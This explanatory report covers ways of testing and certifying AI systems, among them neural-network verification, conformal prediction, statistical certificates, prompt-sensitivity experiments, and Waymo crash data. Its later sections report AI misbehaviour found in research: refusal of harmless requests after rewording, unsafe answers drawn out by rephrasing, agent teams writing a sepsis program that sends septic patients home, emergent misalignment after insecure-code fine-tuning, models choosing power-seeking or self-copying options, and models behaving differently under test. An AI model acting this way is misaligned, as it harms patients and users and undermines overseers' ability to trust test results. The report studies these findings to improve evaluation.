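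The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Given another aircraft's position, course and speed, it advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports no conflict. Engineers had stored this advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so they trained 45 small neural networks to replace it, using less than 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work had simulated 1.5 million encounters. Even if every one had gone well, the rule of three would only have given an upper bound of about 1 in 500,000 on the failure rate for that mix of encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried to prove properties of the networks instead of relying on simulations.

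Each ACAS Xu network has 300 internal units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If engineers knew which units were passing numbers on, the network would reduce to a linear formula, which is easy to check. But 300 units have 2^300 possible on-off patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network on it, but no known method quickly finds a counterexample or rules one out in every case. Their method, Reluplex, lets units temporarily break their on-off rule during the search and splits the problem into cases only when it has to, often for only about 10% of the units.

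Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. On 42 networks, they proved that the advice is never "no conflict" in specified situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. They also found an input on which one network disagreed with the original table, so the engineers planned to retrain that network. Another property failed on 35 networks, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the mistake was in the written property. They left it to future work to prove that an aircraft following the advice avoids collisions.

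For the X-ray system, a company could try to prove that brightening or darkening each pixel by up to two levels never removes the flag from a particular scan. It could not prove that the system flags every collapsed lung, because nobody has a formal specification of one.

### How large a network tools can verify in 2026

Researchers have compared verification tools in an annual competition since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. This share probably overstates how well the tools would do on an arbitrary network, because the competing teams vote on which problems enter the main track.

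The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The largest network in the 2026 competition, an image classifier, has 138 million, though some of its verification problems allow only a single pixel to change. The competition also includes two vision transformers, which share their basic architecture with large language models. Their designers shrank them to between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters to make verification manageable, and they classify only about 60% of images correctly. Large language models have billions of parameters. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two of the main families of formal methods still work only on small networks, although recent progress suggests that engineers will eventually be able to verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters.

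Verification leaves many inputs without a proof, even for modest networks. One classifier used in the competition correctly labels 8,354 of 10,000 test images. The winning tool proved that 6,604 of them would keep the right label if every pixel changed by up to two brightness levels out of 255. It timed out after 1,000 seconds on 658 images. When the designers trained the same type of network to withstand changes of eight levels, its ordinary accuracy fell to 57%, and the tool proved robustness for only 35% of the images. A standard that required proofs over wide ranges of inputs could push companies towards less accurate systems.

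A standard would also have to consider whether to trust the tool. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding agent. The organisers often don't know the right answer in advance, so they catch a false proof mainly when another tool finds a counterexample. They hope to eventually require each tool to output a proof that others can check.

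Many proofs also assume that the network computes in exact arithmetic. Real computers round their numbers, so an input very close to the boundary between two labels can get a different label on different software. The organisers fixed one software version to settle such cases. A company that compresses its verified network to fit on a phone would need a new proof for the compressed version.

For chatbots, it may be more practical to verify a small filter that screens what users type. Another problem set in the competition uses classifiers of about 4,000 parameters, one of which detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The designers generate paraphrases of a question, draw a box around the corresponding numbers, and use the tools to check whether the classifier provably gives the right answer everywhere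 in the box. A proof covers infinitely many points, but a user's phrasing may fall outside every box. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

### Conformal prediction

The mathematician Vladimir Vovk and his colleagues developed conformal prediction from the late 1990s. It works for models of any size because it uses only their outputs. It produces a set of possible answers instead of a single one and guarantees how often the set contains the right answer.

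Suppose a version of the X-ray system assigns a probability to each of a dozen possible findings. The hospital wants a set of findings for each scan, with the right finding omitted at most 5% of the time. It collects 999 scans that the developers did not use in training and for which radiologists have established the right finding.

1. For each scan, the hospital computes a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the system gave to the right finding. A high score means the system did badly.
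2. It sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (999 + 1) × 0.95 = 950 as the threshold.
3. For a new scan, it computes a score for every possible finding in the same way and puts each finding that scores no higher than the threshold into the set.

If the 950th smallest score is 0.8, the set contains every finding that the system gives at least a 20% probability. A scan rated 55% collapsed lung, 30% fluid around the lung and 15% normal gets the set "collapsed lung or fluid".

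This works because, if the new scan came from the same source as the 999 old ones, the score of its right finding is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 950 in 1,000, or 95%, chance of being among the lowest 950, in which case the set contains the right finding. Tied scores can only raise this chance. The argument doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed or on how good the model is.

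A poor model therefore gets the same guarantee as a good one, but its sets are larger. A system that gave all twelve findings the same probability every time would list all twelve for every patient and always be right. A standard that required 95% coverage would also need to limit the size of the sets.

The guarantee depends on the assumption of exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 1,000 scans is equally likely. This holds if the hospital draws all of them at random from one pool. It fails if the 999 scans date from last year and the new one comes from a scanner bought this week, because the new scan's position is then no longer random.

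The 95% is also an average over all the sets of 999 scans the hospital might have drawn. With the set it did draw, the long-run coverage will usually be between 93.5% and 96.5%. If a standard required 95% confidence that the coverage is at least 95%, the hospital would have to use the 961st smallest score instead of the 950th.

#### Coverage for some patients and not others

An overall guarantee can hide a group that the system serves badly. Suppose a system has 90% coverage, made up of 95% for four fifths of patients and 70% for the rest:

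0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%

Out of 1,000 patients, the system omits the right finding for 40 of the 800 in the larger group and 60 of the 200 in the smaller one. The guarantee holds exactly as stated, but it would be of little use to a patient in the smaller group, who might be a child or have had lung surgery.

The hospital can fix this by calculating a separate threshold for each group. For a 5% error rate, it needs at least 19 labelled scans from each group, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list of scores. It also has to know which groups to separate. If it splits its patients by age, sex, scanner and medical history all at once, many groups will have fewer than 19 scans, and it may still have missed the characteristic that matters.

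### Levy and Perl's two-stage certificate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certificate modelled on aviation's failure-rate limits. First, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability and an input domain, the range of variations that the system must withstand. Who should choose the probability is more a political question than a technical one. The developer then runs a test that needs no access to the model's internals, and the system passes if the upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than the authority's limit. Levy and Perl call the upper bound "definitive".

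They consider formal verification unworkable beyond a few thousand units. The 2026 competition results suggest this is too pessimistic for image classifiers and small regions, but the concern is still a fair reason to look for other methods for large models.

#### How the test works

The test relies on RoMA, a method for estimating how often random disturbances, such as a scratched lens, will make a network fail (Levy and Katz, 2021). The tester takes an image that the network classifies correctly and makes hundreds or thousands of slightly altered copies. For each copy, the tester records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong label. The network fails on a copy if that confidence exceeds a threshold, such as 60%.

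If these confidence scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), their average and standard deviation are enough to calculate how often they will exceed the threshold. Levy and Katz give an example with an average of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, so roughly 4% of altered copies should fail.

The scores often aren't normally distributed. In one experiment, they were for fewer than 13% of 10,000 images. When they aren't, RoMA stretches or compresses the scale with a standard formula, the Box-Cox transformation, and checks again. If they still fail, it returns no result. It returned a result for 82% of cases in one experiment and 90% in another. An average over those cases could be too favourable if the network behaves worst on the images for which RoMA returns no result.

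Levy and Katz argue that the results are sound because of the check for normality. This seems too strong, because the check has the least data near the threshold, which is the part of the curve that determines the calculated failure rate. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 copies and finds that the threshold is six standard deviations above the average. A normal curve then implies a failure rate of about one in a billion. But the highest of 1,000 normal scores is usually only a little over three standard deviations above the average, so the tester has no scores near the threshold. If a particular pattern of scratches made the network fail on 1 copy in 10,000, the sample would have a 90% chance of containing no such copy. The calculation would then understate the failure rate by a factor of 100,000.

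#### From one image to a whole category

A certificate has to cover more than one image, so *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends RoMA by running it on sample images from a category, such as aeroplanes, and averaging the results. Measuring categories separately is useful because robustness can vary a lot between them. In the 2021 experiments, altered images of cats failed 2.9% of the time and those of trucks 0.6%.

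In their test of gRoMA, they used 100 images per category and got robustness scores between 99.52% and 99.91%, with an error margin of five percentage points. That margin is about ten times as large as the highest failure rate they measured. To calculate the chance of a larger error, they used Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of n values can stray from the truth if each value lies between a and b:

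chance of overestimating by t or more ≤ e^(−2nt² / (b − a)²)

A robustness score can be anything from 0 to 1. With that range, 100 images and an error of five points, the formula gives a chance of e^(−0.5), or 61%, which is too high for a useful guarantee. Levy and colleagues reported chances below 0.16% because they assumed a much narrower range, which they based on the standard deviation of the scores, again assuming a normal distribution.

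The method also tests only images that the network already classifies correctly. The network in this experiment mislabelled 6.3% of its unaltered test images, and none of those errors count against its robustness score. If a car used such a network, the certified failure rate would not include pedestrians the network missed in clear images.

#### The comparison with exact counts

For very small networks, an algorithm can calculate the exact share of inputs that cause a failure by dividing the whole input region into safe and unsafe parts. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compared RoMA with these exact results on six artificial networks.

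| Exact failure rate | RoMA's estimate |
|---|---|
| 10.60% | 9.64% |
| 20.88% | 20.76% |
| 50.33% | 50.48% |
| 55.44% | 54.44% |
| 68.20% | 67.94% |
| 95.35% | 95.41% |

Every estimate is within one percentage point, which is good accuracy for a test that took about eight minutes, though four of the six understate the failure rate. The comparison covers only networks that fail at least a tenth of the time, and a tester could measure such rates by counting failures in a few hundred samples. It therefore provides no evidence about rare failures. An error of one percentage point is ten million times aviation's limit of one in a billion. On the ACAS Xu networks, the exact algorithm had not finished after 24 hours, so there was nothing to compare RoMA's results with.

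The researchers also tried RoMA on two language models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. When they changed single letters to imitate typing errors, the scores were not normally distributed, even after the transformation. RoMA's estimates of 94.44% and 93.94% robustness were still very close to the true values of 94.61% and 93.84%, which the researchers found by trying every possible change. This result is encouraging, but it again concerns failure rates of around 6%.

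Where the scores aren't normally distributed, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing or redefining the domain until they are, for example by replacing words with similar ones instead of changing letters. They would require the certificate to state which inputs it leaves out. That is honest, but the certificate then covers only inputs that suit the test, and in this example it leaves out typing errors, which people will still make.

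#### The braking case study

Levy and Perl illustrate their proposal with a camera system that brakes for pedestrians. They adopt aviation's limit of one failure per billion hours and divide it among three disturbances (glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise). The developer would then collect images in which the system correctly detects a pedestrian, simulate the disturbances, run RoMA on each image and combine the results.

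The case study is presented as a proof of concept, but it reports no measurements, including the number of images, the failure rate or the result of the check for normality. It therefore shows how a certificate would be organised, but not that any braking system could qualify for one.

The sample size would be a serious obstacle. Levy and Perl note that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate in advance how many samples a limit of one in a billion needs at 99% confidence, but they don't give the number, which is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. At 1,000 images per second, the test would take over 70 million years. Counting failures directly would need only 4.6 billion images, provided none of them failed. The Hoeffding figure is so much larger because the inequality doesn't use the fact that the failure rate is low.

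The units also differ, since aviation's limit is per hour and RoMA estimates a probability per image. A camera that analyses ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour, so if each error counted as a failure, the limit per image would be about 3 in 100 trillion. In practice, a single error may not cause a car to fail if the next image is analysed correctly, but then the developer has to measure how often errors occur in a row.

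#### Whether the bound is definitive

For the certificate, the authority publishes the limit and the domain beforehand, and another laboratory can repeat the test and contradict the result, which isn't possible with a risk file. Levy and Perl are therefore justified in also calling their bound "auditable".

"Conditional" would be a better word than "definitive" for the certificate, given the limitations the paper lists. The mathematics breaks down if the scores aren't normally distributed, sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic failure, and the certificate doesn't cover inputs outside the domain. The true failure rate may also exceed the certified one by chance.

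A standards body could keep the first stage and replace most of the second with counting failures. A computer can easily generate 4.6 million randomly altered copies of test images, and the tester knows the right label for each. If the system labels them all correctly, the tester can claim, at 99% confidence, a failure rate below one in a million for random alterations of those images, without assuming a normal distribution. Extending the claim to other pedestrians would still take many more original images, because altered copies of a photograph all show the same person.

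### When the mix of cases changes

Levy and Perl add up the risks of different conditions by weighting each failure rate by how often the condition occurs:

overall failure rate = Σ (share of cases in a condition) × (failure rate in that condition)

Take a pedestrian detector that fails in 0.1% of cases by day and 5% at night. If 1% of cases are at night, the overall rate is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5% ≈ 0.15%

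If a delivery company then uses the same detector for evening rounds and 30% of cases are at night, the rate is

0.70 × 0.1% + 0.30 × 5% ≈ 1.6%

This distribution shift raises the rate more than tenfold. A certificate for a limit of 0.2% would have been correct in the first setting, but the rate in the second is eight times that limit.

The original test might not have revealed the weakness. Only about 30 of 3,000 random cases would be at night, and a detector that fails on 5% of night cases has a 21% chance of passing all 30. A standard could therefore require a minimum number of cases in each important condition and a separate failure rate for each. The delivery company could then recalculate the overall rate for its own rounds, but it could account only for conditions the testers had separated. If they had recorded the time of day but not fog, the company would have no failure rate for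 fog.

Conformal prediction has the same weakness, because a threshold calculated from mostly daytime cases loses its guarantee when the share of night cases rises. A formal proof is less sensitive to such a change because it covers every input in its region, however often each one occurs. But it doesn't cover inputs outside that region, so a proof about small changes to daytime photographs doesn't extend to photographs of a dark street.

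Levy and Perl propose a monitor that detects when conditions have left the certified domain and brings the car to a safe state. The monitor would help with heavy snow, which looks unlike anything in the test. It would do little about the evening rounds if the domain already included night driving, because each image would be acceptable by itself and only the mix of images would have changed.

### Failures of a property someone has written down

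Formal verification, conformal prediction and statistical certification all limit how often a system violates a property that someone has already written down. The properties proved for ACAS Xu concerned its advice, so the proofs do not establish that two aircraft will miss each other. Conformal prediction starts from a list of possible findings, and if the list doesn't include a swallowed battery, no prediction set will contain one. The braking study tests whether the system keeps detecting pedestrians who are there. It would not count braking hard for a shadow as a failure, although that can also cause a crash.

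ISO acknowledges in its standard that its set of robustness properties "is not exhaustive" and that new ones may appear. Better tools will let people prove more properties of larger networks, but someone will still have to think of each property first.

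## Experiments on how AI behaviour changes with context

A test result is useful to a buyer only if the system behaves in use roughly as it did in the test. Researchers can check part of this by changing one condition at a time, such as the wording of a request, and measuring how much the result changes. Most recent experiments of this kind study language models, and many count how often a model refuses harmful requests, such as requests for help smuggling drugs. Refusal is only a small part of a model's behaviour, but large public collections of harmful requests make these experiments inexpensive to run.

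### Wording and format

To motivate their two-stage certificate, Levy and Perl state that leading language models shift between refusing and complying "at rates of 5–20 percent" when the wording of a harmful request changes slightly. The figure comes from *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025). *Beyond Benchmarks* tested 160 harmful requests from a public safety test, each in 20 trivially different formats that varied, for example, the capital letters or the polite opening sentence. Eleven open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, gave 35,200 responses, which another language model graded.

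Stanovsky and colleagues compared the overall safety scores that the 20 formats produced for each model. The best and worst scores were at least 5 percentage points apart for most models, and 20 points apart for Mixtral 8x7B, the most sensitive one. The 5–20% figure describes these gaps, not how often a model switches. The share of requests on which a model switches could be higher, because switches in opposite directions cancel out in the overall score. Most of the eleven models were small, so "leading" is a generous description of them.

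Some of the spread could be chance. If 16 of the 160 requests were borderline, each equally likely to come out safe or unsafe, running the *same* format 20 times would typically give best and worst scores nearly 5 points apart. But format does seem to have a real effect. When Stanovsky and colleagues compared formats in pairs, they typically found a statistically significant difference in 11 of 45 pairs, where chance alone would produce about two.

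They conclude that approval based on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) will "falsely certify unsafe systems", because no theory predicts which untested format will make a model behave worse. They are right that no such theory exists, but a spread of 5 to 20 points is a better reason to test many formats and report the worst score than to give up on testing.

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, made larger changes to the wording. They sent 370 harmful requests to five models, all since superseded, in five versions: the original English, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of the two languages, and an indirect or hypothetical question. They also sent 250 harmless requests in the same five versions to see whether rewording made the models refuse them.

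| Model | Harmful requests: unsafe answer to the original | Harmful requests: unsafe answer to at least one version | Harmless requests: refused only after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 16.8% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 12.4% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 20.5% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 27.8% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 25.1% | 18.0% |

The most dangerous version differed between models. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, all four rewordings lowered the overall rate of unsafe answers, but 13% of the requests got a safe answer in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one other version. An assessor who looked only at the averages would have thought that rewording made this model safer.

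The column a standard should use depends on who is making the request. A user who types a request once faces something like the average rate. Someone determined to get the harmful answer can try all five versions, so the "at least one" column is closer to that person's success rate, and it cannot fall as more versions are added.

The grader's instructions can affect the measured failure rate as much as the request does. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested 12 versions of the instructions for one grading model. The measured rate of harmful responses from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and most of that difference came from versions that differed only in phrasing. Agreement between graders also depends on the type of failure. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), two grading models agreed almost perfectly on which harmless requests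 a model had refused (a correlation of 0.99) but much less on borderline harmful answers (0.36). A company that may choose its own grader can therefore lower its measured failure rate without changing its product.

### Repeated runs of the same input

A setting called temperature controls how random a chatbot's choice of words is. At temperature zero the model always takes the most likely word, so in principle the same prompt should always get the same response. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, at four temperatures. A grader labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one label over the 20 runs.

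Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% of requests changed label over five runs. Larsen attributes this to tiny rounding differences in the hardware and to inconsistent grading. Zhou and colleagues ran a similar check on two of their models and found no changes of label in 370 requests, although almost all of DeepSeek-V3's repeated answers differed in wording. Part of the gap is probably due to grading, because Zhou and colleagues checked only whether an answer was unsafe, while Larsen counted a change from refusal to partial help. A standard that required "consistent" behaviour would have to define which differences count.

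The instability was concentrated in certain subjects. Of 112 requests involving copyright, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. A model would look steadier on a test made up mostly of clear-cut requests than on a test with many borderline ones.

Larsen concludes that running each request once is not enough, because for one model a single run matched the majority label only 92.5% of the time. This criticism is fair when testing how the model handles a particular request, but one run each of 876 requests still gives an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate, since lucky and unlucky runs tend to balance. The majority label can also mislead, because a request that produces harmful instructions in one run out of 20 counts as safe. If 10,000 people send that request, about 500 will get the instructions.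 *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) criticises earlier work for measuring instability without converting it into the number of incidents expected at realistic volumes, which a standard would need.

### Tools, long tasks and other agents

Companies increasingly use models as agents that run code, edit files and divide work among themselves. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single agent with a team built from the same model. The team had one project manager and eight programmers. They used five Claude models from Anthropic and ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

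In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions said it should catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, because catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 of the 28 septic patients in the test, at $4,000 each. Even if the program discharged the missed patient and the 72 patients without sepsis, at $500 each, the average cost would be $1,445. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents gave up.

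Teams of agents gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, where the agents built a news recommender that had to trade readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An assessor could not have predicted the second set of results from the first, or either set from tests of a single agent.

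To find the cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it harmed patients, and less likely to fix it if they did notice. The researchers call this pattern diffusion of responsibility, after the tendency of human bystanders to leave an emergency to someone else. On the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but only 4 points higher once the analysis accounted for these behaviours. The behaviours explained much less of the gap on the news task.

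Some remedies that a standards committee might think of first, such as having agents review each other's work, did not work reliably, even when the agents were told to look for safety problems. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better, and combining this with a written safety specification was the most reliable. Requiring "independent review" would thus have given an auditor something to check without reliably fixing the safety problems.

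The study covers only Claude models, and the researchers picked tasks on which earlier work had already found a gap, so its numbers don't show how much worse teams are in general. But it does establish that testing one agent can't replace testing the team.

Failure rates on long tasks are also hard to predict from failure rates on single steps, so the laboratory has to run whole tasks. If an agent makes a serious mistake in 1% of steps, and the steps are independent, it has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 steps. But it may also notice and correct its mistakes, so multiplying step-by-step rates could give an estimate that is much too high or much too low. On legal work, the National Law Review reports large gains in consistency from using simpler tasks, and recommends splitting long queries into shorter ones.

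Models can also behave differently when they recognise that they are in a test.

### A failure that experts did not predict

Developers often fine-tune a finished model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models to write code with security holes. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material.

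*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict this result, which makes it a clear example of an unanticipated failure. The paper's explanation is that a model can learn to misbehave only in the trained task, but training tends to make it misbehave more generally because that is a more stable and efficient solution.

The comparison with teaching material suggests that such problems are hard to catch by inspecting training data. An inspector would have found insecure code in both datasets, but only one caused the broad change. Testing the model on coding tasks would also have missed the harmful answers, because they came in response to other kinds of questions. A random sample of general questions could have revealed the failure even if nobody had anticipated it, but a company that has just fine-tuned a model to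 write code has little reason to test it on anything else. A standard could require providers to repeat their general tests after any fine-tuning, however narrow.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that bad behaviour spread further to other subjects when the model had learned the original task well. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models whose bad behaviour seemed to disappear almost at once after a few good examples. This effect depended largely on the length of the training responses, and once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could switch the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. A provider that tested such a fix only once might wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem.

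Researchers also disagree about how to measure the effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that a single misalignment rate captures the broad size of the change reasonably well. However, models with similar rates can misbehave in different ways, and a low rate can hide a large shift in one behaviour. This is a reason to report a separate rate for each kind of harm.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

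A company may test a chatbot on 1,000 requests and then serve billions. By the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 900 requests can infer a failure rate of at most 1 in 300, which could still mean 300 failures in 90,000 requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to get more information from each test request.

A refusal tells the tester little, but the same request might produce a harmful answer once in 1,000 runs. The tester can estimate this probability, p, by running the request many times or by reading off the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words. Some requests are much riskier than others, and the risk of the worst one grows as the number of requests, n, increases. Jones and colleagues found that it often grows in a regular way:

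−log p(worst of n requests) ≈ C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that the tester fits to the ten riskiest requests in the sample.

Suppose the worst of 100 requests produces a harmful answer 1 time in 1,000, and the worst of 1,000 requests does so 1 time in 100. If p is the probability of a harmful answer, −log₁₀ p has fallen by a third, from 3 to 2. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in requests, it will be 1.33 for 10,000 requests and 0.89 for 100,000. The worst request would then produce a harmful answer about 5% of the time for 10,000 requests and 13% of the time for 100,000.

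Many small risks can also add up. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 900 requests to forecast the risk in 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried for the worst request, some as small as 100, the figure was 72%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

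The researchers also tested whether a model would choose options that gave it more power, kept it running or let it copy itself elsewhere. They varied the background instructions that a company gives its model. On individual multiple-choice questions, their forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by 0.05 on average. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may be a poor guide to what an agent does with real tools.

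This is good for a hundredfold extrapolation, and a developer could use it to decide where to test further. The forecast is not a bound, because nothing guarantees that the curve continues in the same way. The method also assumes that requests in use come from the same source as the test requests, but people who want harmful answers will adapt their requests. The tester also has to name the behaviour in advance, and nobody would have thought to forecast how often a model fine-tuned on insecure code gives toxic answers to general questions.

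### What a test clause would need

A standard would first have to specify the test conditions, or at least require the provider to report them. These include the model version, background instructions, temperature, tools, any other agents, and the grader and its exact instructions. Otherwise two laboratories could test the same product and get failure rates as different as 13% and 38%.

It would then need a plan for sampling contexts and a way to tell how far the result applies beyond the sample. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards institute NIST, addresses the second point. According to ExecutiveGov, it distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions.

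Suppose a chatbot always answers the same 80 of 100 test questions correctly and always gets the other 20 wrong. Its accuracy on this benchmark is exactly 80%, however many times the test is repeated. But if the 100 questions are a random sample of what users might ask, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on all such questions runs from about 72% to 88%, and only testing more questions can narrow it.

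For most chatbots, part of the variation lies between questions and part between runs of the same question. With n questions and k runs of each, the uncertainty in the average is

standard error = √(B/n + W/(nk))

where B is the variance between questions and W the variance between runs. Keller and colleagues use statistical models that separate such components. If B is 0.12 and W is 0.04, 100 questions asked once give a margin of about ±8 points. Asking each question ten times reduces this only to ±7, while asking 200 questions once reduces it to ±5.5 for a fifth of the work. Repeated runs are still worth paying for when rare failures on particular questions matter.

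For example, a standard for a pharmacy assistant might require a test of 500 randomly chosen customer questions, each run three times in each of three wordings, for a total of 4,500 answers. Suppose the product passes only if the whole interval for the rate of dangerous answers is below 3%. If ten questions get a dangerous answer every time, 90 answers, or 2%, are dangerous. Treating all the answers as independent gives an interval of 1.6% to 2.5%, so the product would pass. But only the 500 questions are independent, which gives an interval of about 1% to 3.7%, so the product should fail. The standard would therefore have to specify how to calculate the interval as well as require one.

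#### How far the published guidance goes

NIST has also drafted AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests of language models and agents, and took comments until 31 March 2026. NIST says in its announcement of the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". In July 2026 it started a testing programme with data that developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Hidden data prevent a model from scoring well just because the questions were in its training data, but they may not resemble a particular customer's use.

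ISO and IEC use language that is closer to binding. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (TS 42119-2, 2025) applies an existing series of software-testing standards to AI. Testers must follow the series' processes and document their work in its format. They identify risks, rank them by likelihood and consequence, and choose tests to match. The specification adds two levels of testing to the usual ones for software, one for data quality and one for the model.

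When the identified risks determine the tests, as in the European draft on risk management, nobody designs a test for a failure that isn't listed. The sepsis experiment also shows a limitation of testing components one by one. ISO/IEC describes integration testing as a check that components work together as specified, but eight modules can work together as specified and still send septic patients home. Only a test of the complete system against its safety goal would reveal the problem.

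The specification calls it essential to monitor a model in use by periodically repeating the initial model tests. This is a good way to find out whether an update has changed the model. If the customers have changed instead, the score on the original questions will stay the same, even if the model now works less well for the people using it.

### How common the tested contexts are

None of these experiments measures how often its conditions occur in real use. The 27.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro is a share of 370 deliberately harmful requests, and hardly any customers write in a programmed mixture of English and Chinese. The 59-point gap applies to teams facing two goals that conflict by design. Some real projects have such goals, but the experiment doesn't measure how many.

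A laboratory can measure how often a system fails under each condition, but not how often that condition occurs in real use. Suppose a certain phrasing produces a harmful answer 20% of the time. If one request in 10,000 uses that phrasing, it adds 0.002 percentage points to the overall rate of harmful answers. If someone posts the phrasing online and one request in 100 then uses it, it adds 0.2 points, although the model hasn't changed. Providers can learn how common each condition is only from usage records. In March 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a report on the difficulties of monitoring deployed systems.

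## What deployed systems and single incidents have shown

Usage records can fill some of the gaps that laboratory tests leave, because they include conditions that no tester chose. A company or regulator can calculate a failure rate by counting failures over many uses. Studying a single failure closely may explain its cause but gives little idea of how often it happens.

### Waymo's crash rate and the closed freeway

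Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, publishes unusually detailed crash figures. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. The gaps were larger for pedestrians and cyclists. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports that the company calls this an 82% reduction. Together, the two figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers.

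With 185 crashes, chance could only move the reduction to between about 79% and 85%. The human figure of 1,026 crashes is less certain because it is an estimate. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo described the company's method for its first 56.7 million miles, all on ordinary streets. They took human crashes from police records in the same cities, gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, and added an estimate of injury crashes not reported to the police. Even if this method produced a human figure twice the true number, Waymo's cars would still have had 64% fewer injury crashes.

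The comparison group is ordinary drivers, including drunk and tired ones, and many of them drive old cars. This is a fair comparison for judging whether robotaxis make a city safer, but a sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat.

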